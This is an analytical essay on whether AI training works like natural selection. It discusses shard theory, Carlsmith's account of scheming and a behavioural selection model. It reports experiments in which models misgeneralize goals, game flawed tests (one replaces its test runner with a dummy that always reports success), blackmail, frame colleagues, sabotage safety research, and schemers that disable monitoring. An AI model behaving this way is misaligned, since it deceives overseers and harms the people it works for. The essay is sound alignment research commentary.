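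His framework still shows a difference in where **M** comes from. In natural selection, it comes from the variation in the population. If every beetle is exactly 11 mm long, being longer may be a great advantage, but the covariance is zero and selection can't change the average until a mutation produces a longer beetle. Strong selection also uses up variation, which slows further change. In plain gradient descent, **M** is a constant step size, so the program can move a parameter in whichever direction improves performance, even if no other network already differs in that direction. More elaborate algorithms set **M** differently. Adam, for example, rescales the step for each parameter using a record of recent gradients. The fiftyfold difference in the two-option case is therefore not a forecast for language models, whose training also involves many choices at once.

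Turner's explanation of why people don't aim at genetic fitness relied on a similar lack of variation in how much early humans valued fitness. Gradient updates can partly avoid this problem because they don't need a population of different networks, but they do need different actions. If the robot never reaches for a can, the program never records a reward for doing so and has nothing to reinforce. Proofs that reinforcement learning will eventually find the policy with the highest reward assume that the learner tries everything often enough, but Turner notes that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

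### One network and many situations

The Price equation doesn't specify what to count as the population. If we count the network as the individual, the population has only one member, so the covariance is zero and all of the network's learning falls into the second term, where selection plays no part. If we count its possible actions as individuals instead, the same learning looks like selection. Borgstede handles this in animals by applying the equation twice. Learning first appears in the second term, as a change within one animal. He then applies the equation within that term to the animal's behaviour over many episodes. Since episodes don't have offspring, he replaces fitness with events, such as finding food, that predicted fitness in the conditions that shaped the species. These events are proxies in the sense that alignment writers use, and the more strongly a behaviour covaries with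 them, the more the animal learns to do it.

Each reward in training slightly changes a single set of parameters, so the program doesn't have to breed a new network from the successful one. Natural selection instead acts on separate variants that compete, leave copies and die out. One could still describe the gradient as picking the best available small change, and neither process takes later steps into account. But the other possible changes never existed as rival variants, so they can't survive at low frequency and become common later.

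Another simplification in the two-option case is that each option has a logit of its own. A network computes all its logits, in all situations, from the same parameters. For the replicator-style update that Hennes and colleagues propose, a reward in situation *s* changes the logit of option *b* in another situation *s′* by approximately

$$\Delta y(s',b) \approx \eta \sum_a \big[\nabla_\theta y(s',b)\cdot\nabla_\theta y(s,a)\big]\,A_a$$

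where η is the learning rate. The part in square brackets measures how far the two logits depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is zero, what happens in one situation has no effect in the other, as if two populations of beetles lived on separate islands. If it is large and positive, a robot that gets rewarded for reaching for a can also becomes more likely to reach for a bottle. If it is negative, the robot becomes less likely to do so.

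Selection has side effects too. A gene that makes a beetle's legs longer may also lengthen its antennae, and Frank's metric **M** has entries for traits that vary together. So shared parameters don't make networks entirely different from organisms. But the pattern of side effects depends on how the organism or network is built. A developer who knows which human drives changed together as humans evolved can infer very little about which of a model's habits will change when training rewards one of them.

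### What a reward changes inside the network

Turner describes reward as building a learner's thinking step by step. In his main example, someone goes for pizza with friends after work. The rewarding taste strengthens some of the thoughts that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see the friends" and "the shop is nearby". In this account, a reward is more like a tool that shapes whatever the person was doing and thinking at the time than a statement of how good the evening was.

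If this is right, two learners with identical records of reward can end up with different motives. Someone who went for the pizza is likely to become keener on pizza, and someone who went for the company keener on the friends. The replicator equation can't represent this difference, because it includes only each type's share of the population and how well that type does.

Turner's original wording, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, made the process sound more conservative than it is. A simplified version of the rubbish-collecting robot shows why he later changed it. Suppose the robot's logit for reaching depends on three detectors inside its network, each multiplied by a number called a weight:

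- The can detector is active and has a weight of 0.5.
- The tile detector is active, because the floor has tiles, but its weight is 0, so it has no influence on the arm.
- The window detector is inactive, because no window is in view.

The robot has a 20% probability of reaching for the can. It reaches, and the attempt earns a reward 1 higher than average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy gradient adds 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 to the weight of each active detector. The can detector's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.58, as Turner's first account would predict. But the tile detector's weight also rises, from 0 to 0.08, although it did nothing to make the robot reach. The update has therefore created a new influence on the robot's behaviour as well as strengthening an existing one. The window detector's weight stays the same because it was inactive.

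The parameters *inside* the tile detector don't change at this step, because changing them would not have affected the arm while the weight connecting the two was 0. After the step they can affect it, so later rewards adjust them too. A new tendency can therefore grow from a connection that initially had no effect. Natural selection could favour a link between tiles and reaching only after a mutation had created the link and it had helped its bearers.

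Whether the robot keeps its new response to tiles depends on the rest of its training. If there is as much rubbish on carpet as on tiles, other attempts will tend to cancel the change. If all the rubbish lies on tiles, the tile detector stays as useful a guide as the can detector, and the robot may end up reaching for things in any tiled room. This is roughly like a useless gene spreading because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Sexual reproduction gradually separates such genes by shuffling them into new combinations, whereas a network needs varied training data to separate useless cues from useful ones.

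The network's existing representations matter a great deal here. If it had no tile detector, the reward could not have connected one to the arm. Training can build new detectors, but Turner suspects that extending existing ideas is easier. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general. Building on existing ideas would help explain why a creature with no concept of genetic fitness came to value food and company instead, and it gives the content claim some support that doesn't rely on evolution. It also means that the things that accompanied reward in training are only candidates for what a system will come to value. Predicting which ones it will value requires knowing which it could represent and how strongly each was already connected to its behaviour.

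Pretraining gives a language model a very long list of candidates, because human writing covers people's feelings, the rules of programming and the way developers train AI systems. In 2022 Turner doubted that a robot near the start of training would think about reward any more than it would think about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood then that pretraining could put thoughts about reward into a model before reinforcement learning, which might well strengthen them.

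## Test whether the selection explanation proves too much

A *selection explanation* accounts for a feature by pointing out that systems with that feature did better in the process that produced them. Most beetles in a wood are brown, for example, because birds ate more of the green ones. Some people reason about AI in the same way. Training favours systems that earn high reward, and a system that wants reward will try hard to earn it, so they expect training to produce systems that want reward. Turner tests this reasoning on a process whose outcome we already know:

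- A process that selects for X produces things that pursue X.
- Natural selection selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
- Therefore humans pursue inclusive genetic fitness.

An argument *proves too much* when its reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Hardly anyone would accept the offers that Soares described, so the conclusion is false and one of the premises must be too. Turner rejects the first premise, the general rule. He adds that even if reinforcement learning does produce systems that want reward, this argument is too weak to show it.

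One defense of the rule is that people do pursue fitness. A critic of the usual analogy argues that they have throughout history, partly by habit and partly by planning, and that furthering a bloodline was arguably the main goal of most nobles. But a bloodline can mean a name and a title as much as genes. The Roman emperor Nerva, for example, secured his succession by adopting Trajan, a grown man from another family. For the rule to hold, most people would also need to have this aim, and most people were never nobles.

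### Why Turner can use evolution here

Turner had rejected DragonGod's evolutionary support for shard theory because he thought evolution was unrelated to the cases the theory covers. He can still use evolution against his opponents, because a counterexample to a general rule doesn't have to resemble the case at hand. If a doctor believes that every rash comes from an allergy, one child with a measles rash proves her wrong, even if her next patient has neither measles nor an allergy. Humans are a counterexample to a rule about all selection because natural selection is a kind of selection. To support an account of how networks form values, natural selection would also have to work like network training.

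This also limits Turner's counterexample. Human history doesn't refute a narrower rule, that selecting for X produces things that pursue X if they can already think about X, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness while human drives were evolving. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025. The narrower rule may still be false, but the evidence against it would have to come from something other than human history.

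The opposite rule, that selecting for X always produces things that want something else, fails the same test, because breeding dogs for friendliness has produced friendly dogs. So anyone who argues from human evolution to the likelihood claim, that training will usually produce a system that doesn't pursue its training objective, also needs a reason to think that AI training is more like human evolution than like dog breeding.

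### Selection of and selection for

Turner's other objection is that training never selects for reward alone. When the robot trains only with red bins, one that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants rubbish in bins or one that heads for red things.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs divide the tube into levels, and the holes in the discs get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness. A small ball would still fall through if someone painted it blue, and a large green ball would get stuck.

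The program would still reward the robot for putting rubbish in its bins if someone painted them grey. In Sober's terms, there was selection for getting rubbish into bins but only selection of policies that head for red things, as with the green balls. Turner's phrase "equally strong selection" blurs this difference. But his objection still holds, because the bins stayed red throughout training. The program gave the same reward whichever motive led the robot to fill them, so it had no information to distinguish those motives.

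Sober's toy also suggests a flaw in the argument that a system "was selected for reward" and so must want it. Being small causes a ball to reach the bottom, which is what being selected means in this toy. Earning reward is more like reaching the bottom than like being small, since it is the result that training measures. We still have to find out which property of the system produced that result, and wanting reward is only one candidate.

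### Circuits, synapses and rocks on a beach

Selection explanations can also apply to the parts of a single mind. Turner's remark that selection reasoning often proves too much was partly about his own work. Early versions of shard theory focused on selection pressure on neural circuits, which he now considers misguided.

DragonGod suggested that the explanation might instead prove too little, because it had not predicted which values mammals would have and so might not explain anything. But DragonGod had some hope that knowing more about the conditions might allow real predictions. Evolution sometimes produces similar features independently, so perhaps strong selection on a particular measure in a particular environment pushes its products towards a common type.

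The two complaints are compatible. If an explanation fits almost any outcome, it would also have fit outcomes that didn't happen, and we can't use it to predict which outcome will happen.

Philosophers of biology still debate whether parts of a brain undergo selection at all. Many philosophers hold that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. According to the leading theory about zebra stripes, for example, they deter biting flies. This effect also helps explain why zebras have stripes, because it led striped zebras to leave more offspring. This view of function also explains malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on its history and not on what it can do now.

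The traditional theory covers only things that reproduce, which neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) generally don't. Justin Garson extends it to things that persist without reproducing. He thinks a synapse gains a new function if it outlasts other synapses because of what it does. He applies the same idea to trial-and-error learning. If a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, the piercing cry persists and acquires the function of summoning him. If Garson is right, early shard theory had a respectable basis, since a circuit could acquire a function by persisting because it led to reward.

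Critics object that the selection explanation would give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away, while hard ones last because they are hard. But nobody thinks the hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles.

Garson first answered that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of survival. Rocks scattered on a beach erode independently, so they don't form one. The philosopher Karen Neander then asked him to imagine a pile of rocks that the waves grind together, so that the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a real population each member interacts with many others, whereas a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. His critics then proposed a rockfall on a mountainside, and later a rock tumbler, where every rock can hit every other.

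Peter Schulte, another critic, suggested that the missing condition was competition. When a fast mouse beats a slow one to a food pellet, the same act feeds her and harms him. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding a soft one, and even wears down a little itself. Garson's current answer, which builds on this, is that members of a population affect one another's chances *by using common resources*, whether they compete for a pool of water or help each other reach it. The rocks share no resource of this kind, so they have no functions.

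By this standard, the circuits of a neural network might form a population. A policy's probabilities must add up to 100%, so a circuit that makes one action more likely leaves less probability for the actions that other circuits favour. But Garson's account requires something that persists, and training does more than preserve or discard existing circuits. For example, when one reward gave influence to the robot's tile detector, no circuit had outlasted another.

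Even if a circuit has a function, the system need not have a matching aim. A zebra's stripes deter flies, but nothing in the zebra aims to deter them. Similarly, a circuit in a robot may have the function of getting cans into bins while the robot as a whole aims at something else.

Functions can also conflict. Garson accepts that a brain's reward system may have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex. In someone addicted to cocaine, it may also have acquired the function of pursuing the drug at the expense of food and sex. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against his theory. Garson replies that the traditional theory allows them too. Among water striders, for instance, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups disfavours it. So we can know what selection favoured at each level without knowing which function will prevail.

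### Two motives and their odds

Selection reasoning is more informative when it separates how common each motive was at the start from how much more reward one earned than the other. Suppose a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning, and either of two motives could guide its answers, getting a high score or writing correct code. The odds that the high-score motive guides an answer, rather than the correct-code motive, are initially 0.4 to 1, so it initially guides about 29% of the model's answers.

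A simple selection rule, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, changes the odds like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,\eta\,(R_1 - R_2)}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the two motives earn over some number of episodes, and η is the strength of selection. If every test in training is sound, correct code gets the highest score, so both motives earn the same reward. The exponent is then zero, and the odds stay at 0.4 to 1 however long training runs.

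Now suppose ten episodes contain a faulty test that only incorrect code can pass. The score-seeking motive earns an extra point in each. With a selection strength of 0.1, the new odds are

$$0.4 \times e^{\,0.1 \times 10} = 0.4 \times 2.718 \approx 1.09$$

The score-seeking motive now guides about 52% of the answers. Ten episodes in which the motives led to different behaviour had more effect than any number in which they led to the same behaviour. But if the score-seeking motive had started at odds of 0.001 to 1, it would have needed about 70 episodes where behaviour differed to guide half the answers.

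Ordinary policy gradients don't follow this rule exactly. When two motives earn equal reward, the more common one becomes even more common, as Barzdukas and colleagues showed. But neither motive gains an advantage from what it aims at. In either case, knowing that a motive earns the highest possible reward isn't enough to predict that it will prevail.

Updating a belief by the rules of probability works the same way, with the starting odds as the prior belief and the difference in reward as the new evidence. Someone who predicts a motive from reward alone ignores the starting odds, which strongly affect the answer when the evidence is weak. For language models, these odds depend heavily on pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one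 of them, the Assistant. If so, the available motives come largely from the characters in human writing, and reward adjusts the odds among them.

Ties can also involve motives with very different consequences. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Section 2.2.1, *Two concepts of an episode*, compares a system that wants as many gold coins as possible in the next ten minutes with one that wants as many as possible over all time. If training gives its rewards after ten minutes, both goals can earn the same amount. Similarly, natural selection has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the future on that scale.

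### Selection on people who understand fitness

The best case for selection reasoning starts from what was unusual about the human example. Human ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness, and natural selection has had very little time to act on people who can. Carlsmith imagines people with a strong reason to act as if they cared about fitness. In this scenario, aliens watching Earth want humans to value having as many children as possible for its own sake. If the aliens learn that humans care about something else, they will destroy the planet 300 years later. They can't read minds, so they judge only by birth rates.

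Carlsmith thinks humanity might manage to keep birth rates high enough, though he sees serious difficulties in coordinating this. People would then have large families for the sake of everything else they value. He adds that the aliens would have had to evolve humans from scratch, while trying to instil the love of children, for the analogy with AI training to be complete. He also notes that in real life few people have as many children as possible to give their values more power later, although some ideological groups do something like it.

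Now suppose that selection for large families continued for thousands of generations among people who understood genetics and had contraception. A desire for sex alone would no longer lead to many children, so people with no other reason to have them would leave few descendants. Eventually, most people might have one of three kinds of motive, each of which would lead to enormous families. They might want descendants for their own sake. They might want something else, such as the triumph of their religion, and have children as a means to it. Or they might have new drives, perhaps an intense love of babies and a disgust at contraception, that led them to have many children without thinking about genes.

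In this scenario, selection would make behaviour match fitness much more closely than it does now, so the present gap exists partly because contraception is recent. Condoms therefore don't prove that selection can't produce the right behaviour, since selection has barely begun to respond to them. But even thousands of generations of selection would not determine people's motives, because selection would act only on how many children they had.

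Unlike natural selection, AI developers can deliberately create situations in which pursuing a proxy doesn't produce the rewarded result. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that was rewarded for collecting gold coins but learned to want anything gold. If developers put it somewhere with gold cupcakes that are easier to get than coins, it goes for the cupcakes and earns less reward, so training can correct it. He therefore finds it natural to take seriously the idea that trained systems will want something close to reward itself, since that goal is harder to separate from reward. But he agrees with Turner that the structure of training doesn't settle the question.

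These tests work best on systems that don't understand them. A system that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time and knows how its training works might give up future coins in a test so that training doesn't change its goal. The better a system understands its situation, the less its developers learn from seeing it make the right choice.

Selection also has to be able to reach a motive through a series of small improvements. A LessWrong writer argued to Turner that a system aiming directly at reward would score well if training found a way to it, because given enough time the system could work out whatever habits a new situation required. The writer did not claim that training would find a way. Carlsmith illustrates the obstacle with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to see how any tiny change to his synapses could make him care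 mainly about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path in a network with an enormous number of parameters, since people once had similar doubts about whether eyes could evolve.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* tries to turn these points into a usable method. It studies *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that influence the system's actions. A pattern "is selected" when its influence grows. The method predicts which patterns will end up in control by mapping the causes and effects of gaining influence. In a simple version for a programming model, the model's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly a second network rates the answer. Those two scores add up to the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when the model is in use after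 training. Long-term results, such as the model gaining power, come after that.

A motive does well if pursuing it also brings about influence after training. That can happen in three ways:

| Motive | Why it does well in training | What to expect in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It wants the reward itself, which leads directly to influence. | It probably continues to do whatever earns reward, including harmful things if those pay. |
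| Schemer | It wants something that it can get only by keeping its influence, so it plays along. | It tries to gain power, perhaps by disabling the systems that people use to monitor it. |
| Mixture of proxies | It wants several things that together bring high reward, such as passing tests and flattering the user. | It depends on the mixture. The model may behave much as it did in training, or may have goals that lead it to seize power. |

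If only one way of behaving earns the highest reward, an ideal model with any of the three motives will behave that way in training. For example, all three will cheat on a faulty test if cheating earns the most reward. So seeing a model cheat doesn't reveal which motive it has, although the difference could matter a great deal later.

The model passes Turner's test because it doesn't imply that human ancestors would want to spread their genes. A mixture of proxies, which is what they had, could do equally well. Since the model allows several outcomes, it needs starting odds to choose among them, and the considerations it offers for setting those odds conflict. Counting goals favours schemers, because a great many long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, though a commenter objected that such counts mean nothing without evidence about which goals networks tend to learn. But schemers have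 to work out why playing along serves their goal. Reward-seekers can skip that step, and a mixture of habits may be quicker still. Training on many kinds of task should favour a general motive over a collection of special ones, but the collection may be enough if the developer uses only a handful of scoring methods. In 2023, Carlsmith weighed similar considerations and put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level system that pursues goals and understands its own training.

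Treating the three motives as equally successful also assumes that a system can do a job equally well whatever its reasons. Carlsmith doubts that this is true of people. He compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do worse, however hard he tried, because distress would distract him and he would be gentler when pushing animals into cages. If values affect performance in AI systems as much as they do in Bob, a schemer may earn less reward than a system that likes its tasks, and training would then favour the system that likes its tasks.

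Developers add another round of selection when they test a system and decide whether to release it. They could offer it a high reward for doing something harmful and make sure it believes the offer. A reward-seeker should accept, and the developers can then retrain it. A schemer wants to be released, so it has a reason to refuse. Such a test can therefore remove reward-seekers but let competent schemers through, unless developers can catch them another way.

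The model's author does not expect real systems to reach any of the three ideals. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining produced. The order of events may matter too, because a model penalized early for a crude way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. The author admits that if early accidents like this strongly shape motives, mapping what leads to reward won't help much in predicting those motives.

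In a 2026 clarification, the author identified a more serious omission. The model leaves out what a system might come to want by thinking about its own motives, and such reflection could turn out to be the main influence on them. The model also largely leaves out culture. Much of what motivates people today comes from cultural evolution and can't be explained by what selection favoured in their ancestors. The author expects something similar in AI systems once they are stable enough to learn from one another over long periods, and thinks their motives will probably keep changing while people use them.

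## Look at the values of trained models directly

Experiments on trained models can test the four claims directly. They can also test the evolution argument if we compare the results with what the argument would have led someone to expect. The argument *predicts* a result if the opposite result would have counted against it, *permits* a result if it fits either outcome equally well, and is *irrelevant* to a result if it has no bearing on what the experiment measured.

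### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to train neural networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained networks reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

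They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system's skills carry over to new surroundings but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Success rates alone can hide the problem. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a network with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a figure that runs to the right will often bump into the coin on the way. The small difference may come from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

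In CoinRun the failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for a network to later find coins anywhere.

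The learned behavior was harder to change in a maze game, where the network controlled a mouse and learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been. The researchers retrained it with the cheese somewhere near that corner, in a region that they gradually enlarged. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable guide to where the cheese was.

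The possibility claim no longer depends on the human example, because reinforcement learning has produced one of its own. The evolution argument is consistent with this result, but it would also have been consistent with the network chasing the coin. CoinRun provides little evidence about likelihood, since the experimenters deliberately built training levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Human history provides no evidence about the difference between moving the coin in 2% of training levels and moving it in none.

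The best evidence for the content claim comes from a game with keys and chests. The network earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network made extra effort to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the game. Keys had led to reward in training, and the network kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful, which is the sort of behavior the content claim predicts.

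The claim is much less helpful for CoinRun, where the coin, the wall and movement to the right all accompanied reward. Langosco and colleagues let the figure pass through the end wall to see which of these the network had learned to pursue. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the training method also used a second network to estimate how well the game was going, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. Two networks with the same history of reward had learned different proxies. In another maze, a network that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, a preference for colour over shape that nobody could have predicted from the human taste for sugar.

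These networks were small and knew nothing outside their games. The researchers also note that they didn't show any of them to be a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches for ways to reach an objective it represents internally. A network can run to the right competently without representing "right" as a goal.

### Insecure code and bad characters

Language models bring far more to their training than a game-playing network does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In these, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński,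 Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, because narrow training had produced much broader misbehaviour.

They also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard tests. Since the code was identical, the difference had to come from what the exchange implied about the assistant. Someone who writes flawed code for a teacher may be perfectly helpful, but someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program probably isn't. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the step to broad misalignment as one from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

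The evolution argument doesn't cover this step. Someone who expected models to go wrong as humans did would have looked for an excessive fondness for insecure code or for something that regularly appeared with it in training, but the training examples never paired insecure code with praise for Nazis. The link between sabotaging a program and admiring Hitler presumably comes from pretraining on human writing, and natural selection involved nothing like pretraining. This kind of fine-tuning also uses no reward, because it trains a model to imitate examples.

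Those answers are far from anything a developer wants, but they may not support the distance claim, because such misbehaviour can depend heavily on small cues. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. That rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answers as Python code.

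In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The models that had learned to write insecure code for teachers had a similar weakness. When a question was presented as class material, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

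Malice that appears on fishing trips but not on road trips barely counts as a learned value, because it doesn't persist across situations. The pattern also differs from the evolutionary analogies about condoms and ice cream, in which the danger arises in surroundings unlike the ones that shaped the creature. Here the danger was greatest in conversations that resembled the bad part of the training, and it nearly vanished elsewhere.

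### A hack with permission

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For instance, a model rewarded for passing tests might make its program exit before the tests run, in a way that the scoring software counts as a pass. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned such tricks in the company's own reinforcement learning environments. According to Golechha and colleagues, the models then misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

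Training had rewarded cheating here, so the models were meeting their training objective when they cheated. Their other bad behavior still needs explaining. It is compatible with the evolution argument, because a creature selected for one thing may have all sorts of other tendencies, but so are models that cheat on tests and are otherwise pleasant.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also produced models that kept reward hacking without becoming broadly misaligned, by adding a sentence to the training prompt that said hacking was acceptable. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems. They had altered the tests so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt mentioned ways of cheating, and in some runs it also said that the model's only goal was to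 pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

They then gave every model the same tests of its wider behaviour. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and finds information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In another, it works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to invent a violation. A second AI system played users in about a hundred further scenarios, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Jose and Stastny averaged the results into a single misalignment score.

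| Training | Hacks by the end? | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model can't cheat | No | Low |
| Tests that it can cheat, no permission | Almost always | Clearly higher, 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Tests that it can cheat, with permission | Almost always | About as low as in models that never hacked |

Training rewarded the same cheating in the last two groups, and both learned to cheat. If the rewarded behaviour determined a model's values, the two groups should have scored about the same on everything else, but they didn't. So selecting for a behaviour didn't determine what else the models would do, even when it fully succeeded in producing that behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that goes straight from "training rewarded X" to a conclusion about values, whether pessimistic or optimistic.

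Human history doesn't help to predict the effect of the extra sentence. Telling a bird that it's fine to feed cuckoo chicks can't change the habits it forms by feeding one. Hubinger and colleagues' point that several objectives can fit the same behaviour implied that the groups could differ in some way, but that point doesn't depend on evolution.

The permitting sentence is usually thought to work by changing what the model takes its own behaviour to mean. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied four other settings and found that asking for an unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much of it the model learned. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training worked better. This also fits a simpler explanation, which is that if the prompt already makes the model misbehave, training has less left to change in the model itself.

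Neither explanation implies that the bad tendencies are gone. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with and without a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the models for their names, using the same answer format as in training. Models trained without the prompt claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it never or almost never did, but when the researchers put the prompt back, nearly all the answers said Hitler. Some versions also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt said *never* to adopt an unexpected character. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method. Telling the finished model that it was in "quarantine mode" or "simulation mode" made it more misaligned.

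Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, because the model learns from its own answers instead of somebody else's. Dubiński and colleagues imitated that condition by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original prompt, 11.6% of its answers on other subjects were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts that only looked similar had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Results were less encouraging for one of the other models they tried.

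### When stated beliefs and behaviour come apart

Prompts work only if a developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could instead learn beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as articles on how reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model's answers favored reward hacking, including in debates and when a prompt challenged this view. Its answers were also more approving of its own cheating than the original model's were.

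Then it learned to cheat, and it became more misaligned than hacking models that had read no such documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and did not overlap with theirs. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misconduct, even though they praised hacking. To check this, they wrote other documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already have. Those documents worked, and after learning to hack, the model cited consequences much more often when it answered ethical questions.

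So what else a reward teaches a model may depend on which ideas were already connected in the model, and asking the model about its beliefs isn't a reliable way to find out. Jose and Stastny used one model, one set of problems and far fewer documents than a developer could afford, so more or better documents might succeed. The experiment gives the distance claim some indirect support, because the developers' attempt to shape values failed while every interview suggested that it had worked. It doesn't support the evolutionary case for that claim, because the obstacle was something the model had read.

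### How often hacking spreads

The likelihood claim depends on how regularly this happens, and the evidence is mixed. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned models from these runs had average misalignment rates of 4% to 6.4% across the tests, mostly because of the tests about blackmail and framing a colleague. Olmo 7B, a small model that had learned about the hacks from documents, framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another, although the two runs differed only in their random starting point. In a further set of runs, the largest model became slightly less misaligned after training.

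Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from permission. The most misalignment on the blackmail and framing tests appeared in runs whose prompts commented on hacking. But the rates were low and the error bars wide, and someone replying in the discussion of the results accepted that this makes it hard to conclude much. The Llama result is therefore evidence that permission *can* separate hacking from wider misalignment, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

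In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found even less misalignment. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on varied programming tasks with flawed scoring. Nobody told the models about the flaws, but both models found them and learned to cheat often, sometimes ingeniously. When GPT-OSS couldn't overwrite the tests, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on six of Anthropic's misalignment tests, except that Kimi occasionally failed the blackmail test, as it had before training.

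Instead of permitting reward hacking, Yudelson and Ivanov then told a model in the middle of its training that hacking was profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. The model cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating without mentioning the warning, and it still didn't become misaligned elsewhere. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that a model turns bad when it learns to do what it regards as wrong. Fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour did produce emergent misalignment in both models, so they weren't immune to it in general.

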